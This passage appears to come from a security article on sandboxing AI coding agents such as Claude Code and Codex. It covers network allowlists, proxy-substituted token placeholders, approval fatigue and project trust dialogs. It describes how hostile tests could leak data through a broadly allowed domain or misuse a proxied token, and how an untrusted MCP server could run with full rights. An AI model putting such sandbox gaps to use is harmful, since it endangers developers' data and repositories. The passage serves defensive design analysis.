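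Allowing a network address can also permit more than the developer intended. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let a program send data out. A project may need GitHub to download code, but a program could use the same access to upload data to an attacker's GitHub account.

Claude Code can reduce the risk of sharing a token by giving the sandboxed command a placeholder. The proxy substitutes the real token only in requests to hosts that the user has approved. A hostile test therefore can't read the token directly, but it can still use it during the session, and if the token permits changes to a repository, the test may be able to make them. A project's own settings can't turn the feature on or choose where the token goes. The feature depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt network traffic.

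Somebody still has to decide which network addresses and secrets a project may use. These decisions are narrower than the one in the trust dialog, and often easier. A developer may not know whether every contributor is honest, but probably knows whether the tests should contact the test database. However, if the agent asks about each address separately, the developer may soon approve those requests out of habit too.

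A disposable machine could already make the trust dialog unnecessary for a project that needs no secrets and little network access. The built-in sandboxes can't do that yet. If Claude Code or Codex removed the dialog and relied only on its command sandbox, a stranger's MCP server could start without a prompt and with the developer's full rights.
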